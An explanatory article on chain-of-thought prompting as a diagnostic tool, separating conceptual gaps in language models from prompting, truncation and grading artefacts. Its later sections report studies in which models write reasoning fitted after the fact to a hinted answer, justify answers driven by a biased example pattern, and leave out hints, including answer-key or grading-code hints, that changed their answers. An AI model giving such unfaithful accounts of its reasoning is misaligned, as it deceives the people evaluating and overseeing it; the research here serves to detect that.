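# Chain-of-thought prompting and conceptual gaps in language models: telling a missing concept from a prompting artefact

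## What are chain-of-thought prompting and conceptual competence?

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, to write out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2022 to raise scores on reasoning problems. It can also help diagnose why a model gets a reasoning question wrong. An evaluator can inspect the written steps, and can run the question with and without them to see how far the answer depended on them. Psychologists have long faced the same problem with infants and animals, when they try to tell whether a subject failed a test because it lacks the ability being tested or because something else got in the way.

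Suppose a bag holds three red marbles and two blue ones, and a model is asked for the chance of drawing two red marbles without putting the first one back. The answer is 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10, because once a red marble has been drawn, only two of the remaining four are red. If the model's recorded answer is 9/25, which is 3/5 × 3/5, the model may lack the concept of dependent events and not understand how the first draw changes the second. But there are at least four other possible explanations. The model may have had the right method but copied 3/5 twice when multiplying. It may have misread the question and assumed the first marble was put back. It may have worked out that case for comparison, then reached its output limit before getting to the case in the question. Or it may have answered 3/10 and added that the answer would be 9/25 if the first marble were put back, and an automatic grader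 recorded the last fraction in the reply.

More training on probability might teach a model a concept it lacks, but it would not help a model whose correct answers the grader discards. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) calls it "auxiliary oversight" when evaluators overlook side factors that lower a model's performance even though it has the ability being tested.

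### Prompts and written steps

A prompt is the text that a user or evaluator gives the model. It contains a question, any instructions, and often a few solved examples to imitate. A model can learn a task from such examples with no further training, so changing the examples is an easy way to change what the model does.

In the standard format, each example pairs a question with a bare answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put the working between the question and the answer. In their best-known illustration, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The standard example states only that the answer is 11. The chain-of-thought example adds that Roger started with 5 balls, that 2 cans of 3 make 6, and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then asked about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and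 bought 6 more. It answered 27 after the standard example, but after the chain-of-thought example it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

Both runs used the same model. The only change was to the solved example, where the added working was about tennis balls and gave no information about apples. Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples by hand and used the same eight for four of their five collections of math word problems. They also used the format outside arithmetic. In one example, the question is whether a pear would sink in water, and the worked answer is that a pear has a density of about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, which is less than water, so it would float.

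Such steps can help partly because a model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and everything it has already written becomes input for the next token. Once it has written "23 − 20 = 3", it only has to add 6 to 3. A problem with more steps gets more tokens, and so more computation. Wei and colleagues also noted that the steps offer a chance to find where the working went wrong. They cautioned that the steps suggest how a model might have reached its answer, but that fully explaining the computation behind the answer remained an open question.

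In 2022, models produced this kind of working mostly when the prompt called for it. Worked examples soon proved unnecessary. Millière and Rathkopf note that a plain instruction to think step by step is enough. Developers then trained models to write long chains of thought without being prompted. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples of these reasoning models. To make one, developers typically take an ordinary language model, train it further on curated samples of worked reasoning, and then reward it for right answers in formal fields where a program can check them.

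With reasoning models, the evaluator often chooses how much reasoning to allow. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 puzzles about who stands in front of whom and varied its reasoning-effort setting from none to high. On the puzzles in their original wording, the model wrote no reasoning tokens at the lowest setting, about 1,000 per puzzle at "low" and about 2,050 at "high". Its accuracy also rose. Testing a reasoning model "without chain of thought" therefore means turning its reasoning off, whereas in 2022 evaluators had to prompt a model to reason step by step.

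### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence in a language from performance in using it, which gave psychology its vocabulary for the marble problem. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, a 2020 article by the psychologist Chaz Firestone, describes the distinction as one between what a system knows and what it does. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. A listener who gets lost in a sentence with four nested clauses knows the grammar but has run out of working memory. By contrast, an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence of Mandarin lacks the knowledge needed to understand it.

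These failures can look alike, so psychologists tell them apart by changing the test. Babies drop their favourite toys with no apparent concern that they will fall. They might not know that unsupported objects fall, or they might just have poor control of their hands. To find out, researchers put on puppet shows for infants in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air, and measured how long the infants looked at each. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised. They knew that unsupported objects fall, but a test that relied on hand control had hidden this.

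Removing an obstacle to performance can also give evidence that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees who grow up around English speakers do not start to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. One project therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among humans and taught him American Sign Language, which needs no vocal tract. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Since he failed even without the vocal obstacle, Firestone thinks it safer to conclude that the competence is absent. Talk of "competence" therefore does not excuse every failure.

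The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf avoid the question of whether a language model can know anything by defining performance and competence without reference to understanding or belief. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard when conditions are right. The capacity does not have to resemble the human one, so a network that had learned a general procedure for adding would be competent at addition even if no human adds that way. A giant table of memorised sums would not qualify, because it could not handle a sum outside the table.

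Performance does not always reflect competence. A student can pass a test without understanding the material by cheating, or fail despite understanding it because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who study language models are alert to the first kind of case but seldom look for the second. In place of panic, they describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can affect models. These are influences that are not part of the competence being tested but can still suppress it.

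**Auxiliary task demands** are things a test requires besides the ability it targets. One study found that people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in deeply nested sentences. The researcher Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback while the models had received none, so only the models had to infer what the task was. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been given.

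**Limits on computation at test time** are caps on how much processing a model can do before it must answer. A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, does a bounded amount of work in each pass, and theorists have shown that many problems with a long sequence of steps cannot be solved in a single pass. Chain of thought is one way round this limit. An experimental model called Huginn shows the effect of extra computation more cleanly, because it can repeat its internal processing as many times as the experimenter likes without writing any text. In one test item, someone tries to make lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars, but has to get larger jars because the (blank) were too big. After a few repetitions the model favours "jars" for the blank, but after more it switches to "glow sticks", the sensible answer. Since the model and the question stayed the same, the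 early answer is poor evidence that the model could not solve the problem.

**Mechanistic interference** occurs when a network has a working procedure for a problem but another process inside it gets in the way. One example comes from networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Researchers who looked inside such a network found that it had formed a general procedure for these sums while its scores on new sums were still low. Answers it had memorised earlier in training were interfering, and the scores recovered only after further training removed those answers. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the network had not learned to add. Because these networks were trained on a single task, the finding shows that interference can happen, but not how often it happens in a general-purpose model.

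Most of the rival explanations for 9/25 fit this scheme. The careless grader does not, because in that case the model behaved correctly and the grader recorded its behaviour wrongly. Such errors are scoring artefacts, and the test should be checked for them before anyone theorises about the model.

The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the whole approach. He holds that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, and that when models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, reconstruct his reasoning as follows. A model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and the text so far fully determine its probabilities for the next word, and the model always computes them. It can't get tired or distracted and compute something worse. A person who stumbles over a sentence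 can reread it and recover, but for a model, Katzir writes, "further time and resources are of no use".

Hu and Levy reply that there is still a natural place to draw the line between competence and performance. They locate competence in the probabilities a model assigns to strings of words, and performance in its responses to prompts that ask about those strings. In their experiments, the two often disagree. They add that a model may correct its errors when the prompt includes examples, or when it can write out its reasoning before answering. The effect of written reasoning is strong evidence against the claim about time and resources.

 

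Katzir is right that weights and text fix the probabilities, but they do so for one prompt at a time, and a claim about competence covers many prompts. The same weights produced both a wrong and a right answer to the cafeteria question. The part of Katzir's objection that survives is that an evaluator has to decide which kinds of help reveal an ability and which supply it. Hu and Levy grant that examples in a prompt give the model an opportunity to learn, so a model that succeeds after seeing them may have just learned the method from them. Hu and Levy's dividing line also suits grammar better than it suits the marbles problem, where the right answer may become probable only after the model has written out its working.

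### What counts as a conceptual gap

Philosophers disagree about what concepts are, but a test can use a modest definition. A model that has the concept of dependent events should be able to tell instances from non-instances. For example, it should recognise that draws from a bag of marbles are dependent when the marbles stay out, but not when they are put back. It should be able to make the same distinction with playing cards or raffle tickets. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026), a survey, illustrates this generality with the concept of a horse, which covers horses of any breed, size or colour. The model should also be able to draw consequences from the concept, such as that once a bag's only three red marbles have been removed, the chance of drawing another red one is zero. This last requirement fits a view that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic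 Large Language Models*, that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts.

A model may do well on some of this but badly on the rest. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025), a paper about human concept learning, argues that having a concept is a matter of degree, and test results are easier to describe that way. For example, a model that reasons correctly about dependence in problems about marbles but not in problems about medical tests has part of the concept.

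A single answer cannot show whether a model has conceptual competence. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, observes that an isolated failure rarely rules out a capacity that other evidence supports. Van Duijn and colleagues add that an isolated success does not establish one. Jiang and Zhai treat a claim of competence as a claim about all the problems that one rule governs, including larger problems and equivalent wordings. They gave models lists of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the two people at the ends of the line. In a second version of each puzzle, they reworded some statements ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffled the list, which left the answer unchanged. With 1,024 names, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original versions correctly, but it got both versions right in only 56.8% of the pairs with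 usable answers.

Such a test can show that a model doesn't apply the rule reliably, but it can't prove that a model does, because there is always a larger case left to test. It also doesn't identify the cause of a failure. A model that makes a mistake on a list of 1,024 names may understand the idea of order but have trouble finding the relevant statement.

A conceptual gap is a model's inability to apply a concept. It appears across many items that need the concept and persists after an evaluator has removed other obstacles. A prompting artefact is a failure or success that comes from the wording, format or limits of the prompt rather than from the ability under test. For example, a model can succeed because a worked example shows it the method.

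The condition about obstacles is needed because a pattern of errors can also mislead. Models that learn in training that A is B often cannot work out that B is A. For example, they can name a celebrity's parent but fail to name the celebrity when given the parent. This failure, known as the reversal curse, recurs across many facts and can be mistaken for a missing grasp of symmetry. But van Duijn and colleagues report that models easily reverse facts given in the prompt, so the problem lies in how training stores facts.

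Putting the facts in the prompt is one kind of repair test, in which an evaluator removes one suspected cause of failure, or supplies one missing piece, and runs the same items again. In the marble example, the evaluator could raise the length limit, or state that the first marble stays out of the bag, and check whether the model still answers 9/25.

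## What does it show when step-by-step prompting turns failure into success, or does not?

In one simple repair test, a model gets each question twice, once where it must answer immediately and once where it can write out its steps first. Each of the four possible outcomes has more than one explanation.

| Answering at once | With written steps | What this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
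| Wrong | Right | The model has the concept but could not apply it without writing | The prompt may have taught the method, or an output limit may have cut off the direct answer |
| Right | Wrong | The model can reach the answer, and the steps led it astray | The direct answer may be a lucky guess, or the grader may have misread the longer reply |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model may lack the concept | Some other obstacle may remain in both runs |
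| Right | Right | The model can handle this question | It may have memorised the answer or used a shortcut |

Suppose a model answers 9/25 to the marble problem when it responds immediately, but 3/10 when it writes out its steps first. To get 3/10, it had to change the second fraction from 3/5 to 2/4, which takes some grasp of dependent draws. The evidence is weaker if the prompt included a worked example about dependent draws, because the model could have copied the method.

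### Why one pass may not be enough

A transformer can do only a limited amount of computation in each pass because its input goes through a fixed number of layers, each working on the output of the one below. Every token the model writes and reads back gives it another pass through all the layers.

How much chain of thought helps depends on how many tokens the model writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a transformer can compute as the length of its input, n, grows. If it answers at once, it can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can handle. Allowing about log n written steps adds little, and the model still cannot solve every case of a problem such as finding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. With a number of steps proportional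 to n, it can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols in order and updates its state after each one. If the number of steps can grow as a fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proof shows that t written steps are enough to imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The limits assume some widely believed but unproven conjectures about complexity, and the positive results assume a slightly idealised transformer.

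A model can have the right procedure and still fail when it must answer immediately, because it has too few forward passes to carry the procedure out. This is the main reason success with written steps is evidence against a missing concept.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a problem that amounts to turning an object repeatedly and naming its final orientation, out of 60 possibilities. Models trained to write down the running result after every turn got every problem right, even with 128 turns. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what guessing would give. Extra tokens alone did not help, so the benefit came from what the steps contained.

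They also trained networks to answer without steps. Accuracy collapsed at 16 turns with two layers and at 64 turns with four, but networks with eight layers still got 88.6% right at 64 turns. On ordinary maths benchmarks, open reasoning models lost between 52 and 82 percentage points when the researchers erased their chains of thought.

The theory cannot be used to diagnose a particular failure, though. Its limits apply as inputs grow without bound, so a model may be able to answer a short question in one pass. A model may also fail at something it could compute in one pass, because it never learned how during training. He and colleagues saw this on a related problem, where networks without intermediate steps got only a quarter of the answers right, although a network of fixed depth can in principle solve it.

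### The switch on ordinary benchmarks

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compares direct answers with written steps in three older models: Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. None has a hidden reasoning phase, so a short reply leaves little room to work through the problem. The tests were GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (harder mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science) and HumanEval (writing short Python functions). Each model answered 800 questions per benchmark, except on HumanEval, which has only 164. The table gives the percentage correct for direct answers, then for written steps.

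| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

Written steps added 54 to 68 points on the two maths benchmarks but at most 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC. On HumanEval, they raised the largest model's score by 23.2 points and lowered the smallest model's by 28.7.

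The maths results suggest that the model does not generally lack the concepts involved. Kurtulush sorted the GSM8K problems by how many calculations they need. When Qwen-32B had to answer immediately, it solved 54.2% of the problems that need one calculation but only 18.0% of those that need four to six. When it wrote out its steps, it solved more than 90% of both groups. If the model didn't understand phrases such as "half as many", it should have kept failing even when it wrote out its steps.

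The ARC results are harder to interpret. In 2018 no system did significantly better than chance on this set, but these models score 82% to 95% without any steps. They may be far more capable than the 2018 systems, or the questions may have been in their training data. Either way, such high scores leave little room for steps to help.

An unchanged average can also hide many changes in individual answers. Qwen-7B scored 90.5% on ARC both with and without step-by-step prompting, but it answered 39 questions correctly only with steps and another 39 only without them. Some of these changes may be noise, since even a small rewording can alter a model's answers. Comparing two versions of the direct prompt would show how many answers change from rewording alone.

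### Scoring errors and output limits

Kurtulush's first draft, from May 2026, reported that writing out steps greatly lowered models' scores on MMLU and ARC, but this was a scoring artefact. The grading program took the first standalone capital letter from A to D as the model's answer. A model that works through the options usually mentions A first, so the program recorded A regardless of the model's final choice. When Kurtulush changed the program to look for the final answer, the penalty disappeared. The false result had matched the study's prediction, which gave less reason to doubt it.

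A different error affected HumanEval. The program that ran the models' code failed to strip out control markers, which made correct code crash. This lowered Qwen-32B's direct score from 62.2% to 15.9%, so written steps looked much more helpful than they were. In the corrected paper's breakdown of HumanEval by depth, Qwen-32B's direct scores still average about 15.9%, so the breakdown evidently uses the old scores and is best ignored.

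The two conditions also had different output limits. Models answering at once could write at most 32 tokens on GSM8K, MMLU and ARC, 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval, while models writing steps had 2,048. A model that ignored the instruction and began to calculate might have reached the limit before giving an answer. Kurtulush replies that the models did well on MMLU and ARC under the 32-token limit. But those questions need only a letter, whereas a model is more likely to start calculating on a word problem, and a grader may then take an intermediate number from the unfinished reply as the answer. This would happen more often on longer problems, so truncation could also explain part of the decline with depth.

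Kurtulush concedes that the study cannot separate the effect of written steps from that of more computation. The filler experiments by He and colleagues help separate the two, because filler of the same length did not preserve the models' accuracy. But those experiments used different models and do not show whether truncation lowered Kurtulush's direct scores.

The HumanEval results are weaker evidence than the maths ones. Without steps, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model outscored the 32-billion-parameter one by 12 points, which suggests that something besides coding ability affected the direct scores. Kurtulush does not explain the smaller model's losses.

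### Knowing the method and carrying it out

The split between maths and other subjects also appears beyond Kurtulush's three models. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Written steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without. The researchers then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's reply.

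They also tried to find out which part of the work the steps help with. They had models translate each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program for a maths problem. The model then answered directly from the plan or worked through it step by step, or a computer executed it. For many models and datasets, most of the gain came from working through the plan rather than just having one, and letting a computer execute it usually produced even better results.

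This matters for diagnosis because making the plan requires much of the conceptual understanding. A program that gives the right answer when a computer runs it must relate the quantities correctly. If the model that wrote it then gets the answer wrong, the error is in the execution. In the marble problem, a model that writes 3/5 × 2/4 and then answers 9/25 has set the problem up correctly but made a mistake in the calculation.

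Newer models make it harder to compare step-by-step reasoning with direct answers by changing the prompt alone. By 2025, many chat models wrote out steps without being asked, and telling them to do so changed little. For reasoning models, the instruction brought marginal gains in accuracy, if any, and used more time and tokens. So when two prompts give the same score, the model may have reasoned both times. Sprague and colleagues guarded against this by tracking where in each reply the answer appeared.

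### When written steps do harm

Psychologists have found that people do worse at some tasks when they put their thoughts into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, adapted six of these tasks for language models. In one, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to judge whether a new string followed them too. People can often do this without being able to state the rules, and some studies find that they do worse when they try to state them.

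When Liu and colleagues tested whether models could learn patterns from examples, GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered immediately and 64.4% when it wrote out its steps. Guessing would give 50%, so an evaluator who had seen only the lower score might have concluded that the model could barely learn such patterns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, scored about the same both ways. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 36.3 points below GPT-4o on a subset of the problems, but this is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning because it compares two different models.

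Writing out steps also made all six models tested less accurate at recognising faces, and it slowed the learning of labels that had exceptions to a general rule. It did no consistent harm on the other three tasks. For example, models generally got better at spotting logical contradictions when they wrote their steps, although people get worse when they try to explain how the contradictory statements could both be true.

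Written steps can do harm by separating the answer from the examples it depends on. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models nine sets of problems in which the model has to infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new case. Direct answers beat written steps by 5.1 points on average. The researchers then had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this filler got longer, even though it contained no reasoning that could be wrong. When the researchers moved a model's written steps ahead of the examples, so that the answer again came straight after the examples, accuracy rose substantially but stayed below that of direct answers. Distance therefore explains only part of the harm.

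Reasoning step by step still does not always help newer models. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests the same models with reasoning on and off, using tasks about the letters in words. Reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at a palindrome task and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on four tasks where it already scored near the maximum. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped with commonsense questions about social intent but hurt on some questions about physics and the scope of words.

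Accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, according to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey. Harder questions may lead to longer reasoning, so a link between length and failure doesn't show that length causes the failure. But in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tested models on what people in a story believe or intend, limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the failures. A limit can also cause failures by stopping the model too early, so *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) proposes to treat a drop in accuracy that appears only under a limit as an effect of truncation. Running the same questions with and without a limit would help distinguish failures caused by long reasoning from those caused by truncation.

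### When steps bring no gain

Success with steps can be taken as evidence that a model has a concept, and the lack of a gain as evidence that it doesn't. Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues (2023) drew a conclusion of this kind in *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*. They gave models of the time puzzles that required finding a rule from a few examples, such as a rule for rearranging a list, and applying it to a new case. GPT-4 got 51.4% of the list problems right when it answered directly and 47.6% with written steps. On one set of multiple-choice visual puzzles put into words, its score fell from 69.7% to 59.6%. A few scores rose, including GPT-3.5-Turbo's on a task about retrieving values from a list, which went from 12.4% to 21.0%.

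Gendron and colleagues inferred from these results that the prompt mattered little, and that the models understood the task but could not reason through it properly. They also suggested that such models lack fundamental properties needed for abstract reasoning.

The lack of a gain from step-by-step prompting doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. GPT-4 had to produce the answer to each list problem without options to choose from, so its score of 51.4% is hard to put down to luck. Zheng and colleagues used several of the same kinds of puzzle and found that writing out steps can interfere with an ability that models show when they answer directly. We would expect a flat or lower score in that case as well as when the concept is missing.

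Step-by-step prompting may also fail because the steps are bad. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested models on four games with hidden rules, based on chess, poker, dice and blackjack, and found that chain of thought can make performance worse. They report that the model can divide the task up badly, make a mistake in one of the parts, or draw the wrong final answer from them. When they restructured the steps to address these failures, accuracy rose without any retraining, which shows that one kind of chain of thought can succeed where another fails.

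Gendron and colleagues may still have been right about where the difficulty lay. In another experiment, they asked the models to write a program for the hidden rule. The code almost always ran, but most models scored lower this way than when they answered directly. Zheng and colleagues tested the two stages separately and found that models were better at applying a rule they were given than at working one out. Both experiments are more direct evidence of trouble with finding and stating the rule than the lack of improvement from step-by-step prompting. But stating a rule is different from being able to use it. On a task about translating made-up words, models that wrote steps got 16.65% of answers right, but they both inferred the rule and applied it in only 5.32% of cases. The written rule was often wrong when the answer was right, so it can't be a full account of how the model reached the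 answer.

Failure both with and without step-by-step prompting is also weak evidence of a missing concept when the question is too long. In the rotation problem, Qwen3-32B reached 62% with four turns and 29% with eight when it could finish its reasoning, but at most 7.5% on longer problems. It fails at twelve turns with or without steps, but it probably has some idea of what turning an object does, since it can solve problems with four turns.

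A weakness is more likely to reflect a conceptual gap if it persists across easier questions and several models. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), claims supported by specious numbers influenced models about as much as claims supported by a plausible method. This held for three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B, with reasoning on or off. The models may be unable to recognise that such numbers are worthless, or they may be able to check them but do so only when told. Adding an instruction to check the numbers would help distinguish these explanations.

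### What worked examples contribute

When step-by-step prompting turns failure into success, the model may have learned the method from the worked examples in the prompt. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* by writing examples whose reasoning made no sense.

In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct working adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version finds that the sister has 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. The final answer is right, but a model that copied the invalid method would get new problems wrong.

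The researchers tried both kinds of example on 800 GSM8K problems with text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time. It scored 15.4% with examples that gave only answers, 48.5% with valid working and 39.5% with invalid working. Invalid working therefore produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that valid working did. When the model got a problem right after seeing invalid working, it almost always used sound reasoning, which it can't have learned from the examples.

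Other changes lowered the score much more. Putting the parts of the working in a random order cut it to 23.1%, and using working unrelated to the question cut it to 11.0%, below the score with no working at all. Wang and colleagues conclude that the examples may mainly show the model what kind of reply to write, one that stays on the question and takes things in order, while the ability to reason comes largely from earlier training.

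Valid examples still led to scores 9 points higher than invalid ones, so their logic helped. Text-davinci-003 and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM also kept over 90% of their performance with invalid examples when the researchers scored the intermediate results in the working instead of the final answers. But these were all early models, and the GSM8K problems need only basic arithmetic, which the models had surely met many times in training. With an unfamiliar concept, a valid example might well teach the model something it lacked. An evaluator can avoid this problem by leaving out the examples. Sprague and colleagues found that simply asking a model to think step by step worked about as well as giving it worked examples, and a prompt without examples contains no method for the model to copy.

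## Does the written reasoning show why the model failed?

Suppose a model answers 9/25 to the marble problem, and its chain of thought states that the first draw does not affect the second. This statement doesn't establish that the model lacks a concept, because it is also model output, and the real cause of the answer may not appear in the text. A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and readers can't determine how faithful it is from the text alone.

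In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) break faithfulness into several requirements. The steps must matter, so that replacing one with its negation would change the answer. The answer must depend on the steps, not on an unstated factor. The chain must mention everything critical to the answer, though it need not describe every internal calculation. Barez, Wu and colleagues add that the reasoning should be sound, but concede that a faithful chain can record bad reasoning. When a model fails, an evaluator wants an accurate record of its bad reasoning.

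Researchers often assume that a chain of thought records the model's internal computation. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 18.6% of them, the main method relied on this assumption, for instance to diagnose errors.

### How steps and answers come apart

A chain of thought can contain wrong steps and still end in the right answer. In one example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 to work out the perimeter without mentioning the change. Someone marking the steps would record a geometry mistake that had no effect on the answer.

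A model's reasoning steps can also be right when its answer is wrong. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models yes-or-no questions in both directions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Occasionally a model gave identical reasoning both times but did not reverse its final yes or no. The written reasoning in those cases shows no sign of a conceptual gap, and the error seems to lie in the last step.

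The hardest case to spot is a plausible chain that a model writes to fit an answer it reached some other way. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who gave a model a trigonometry problem along with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4. The researchers traced its internal activity and found that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. An evaluator who saw only the derivation might conclude that the model misunderstood cosines.

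### Errors that models repair

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, studied wrong steps that precede right answers by inserting the errors themselves. They took word problems that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B had solved with valid working, changed a number in the working, deleted everything after it, and had the same model continue. For example, in a problem about how many legs three spiders have, they changed the working to 3 × 8 = 22. They counted the recovery as faithful if the model pointed out the mistake and recalculated 24, and as unfaithful if it simply went on to say that there were 24 legs. They labelled the replies by hand because they could not get a language model to do it accurately.

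Faithful and unfaithful recoveries responded differently to the size of the inserted error. All three models recovered more often overall when the inserted number was wrong by 101 than when it was wrong by 1. In GPT-4, the larger error made faithful recoveries more common and unfaithful ones rarer. In Claude 3 Opus, unfaithful recoveries rose sharply while faithful ones fell slightly. In Llama 3, both rose, but the unfaithful ones rose much more.

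A further experiment, on GPT-4 alone, varied how much evidence for the correct number remained in the text. Faithful recoveries were most common when the correct number appeared earlier in the text, and least common when the wrong number appeared twice. Unfaithful recoveries depended much less on this evidence.

Yee and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery. The different responses support this, but they vary too much between models to predict when a model will repair an error silently. The models are also old, and the problems are all arithmetic. Still, a model that writes 22 and then uses 24 evidently has access to the right number, so a false statement in a chain is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge to correct it.

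### Hints that change the answer

The best-known tests of faithfulness change the prompt and check whether the chain of thought mentions the change. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the solved examples in a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the next question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed justifications for their wrong answers. Anyone who believed these justifications would have looked for gaps in the models' knowledge, when the failure was a prompting artefact.

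In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the chain off after each sentence, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue, and checked whether the answer changed. The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Logic questions ranked second on this measure, although writing out steps raised accuracy on them by only about one percentage point. A chain can therefore influence answers without improving accuracy, so unchanged accuracy doesn't show that the steps had no effect.

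*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the hint test to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with and without a hint. Some hints cited an expert's opinion or the model's own supposed earlier answer, and others planted an answer in the question's metadata or in grading code. When a hint changed the answer, Claude acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking chain may still omit what changed the answer.

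In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size. It depended more on the type of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to an answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

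These percentages are rough. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice that of Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for acknowledgement. A second grading method also raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Even so, both studies found that DeepSeek-R1 often does not mention a hint that changed its answer.

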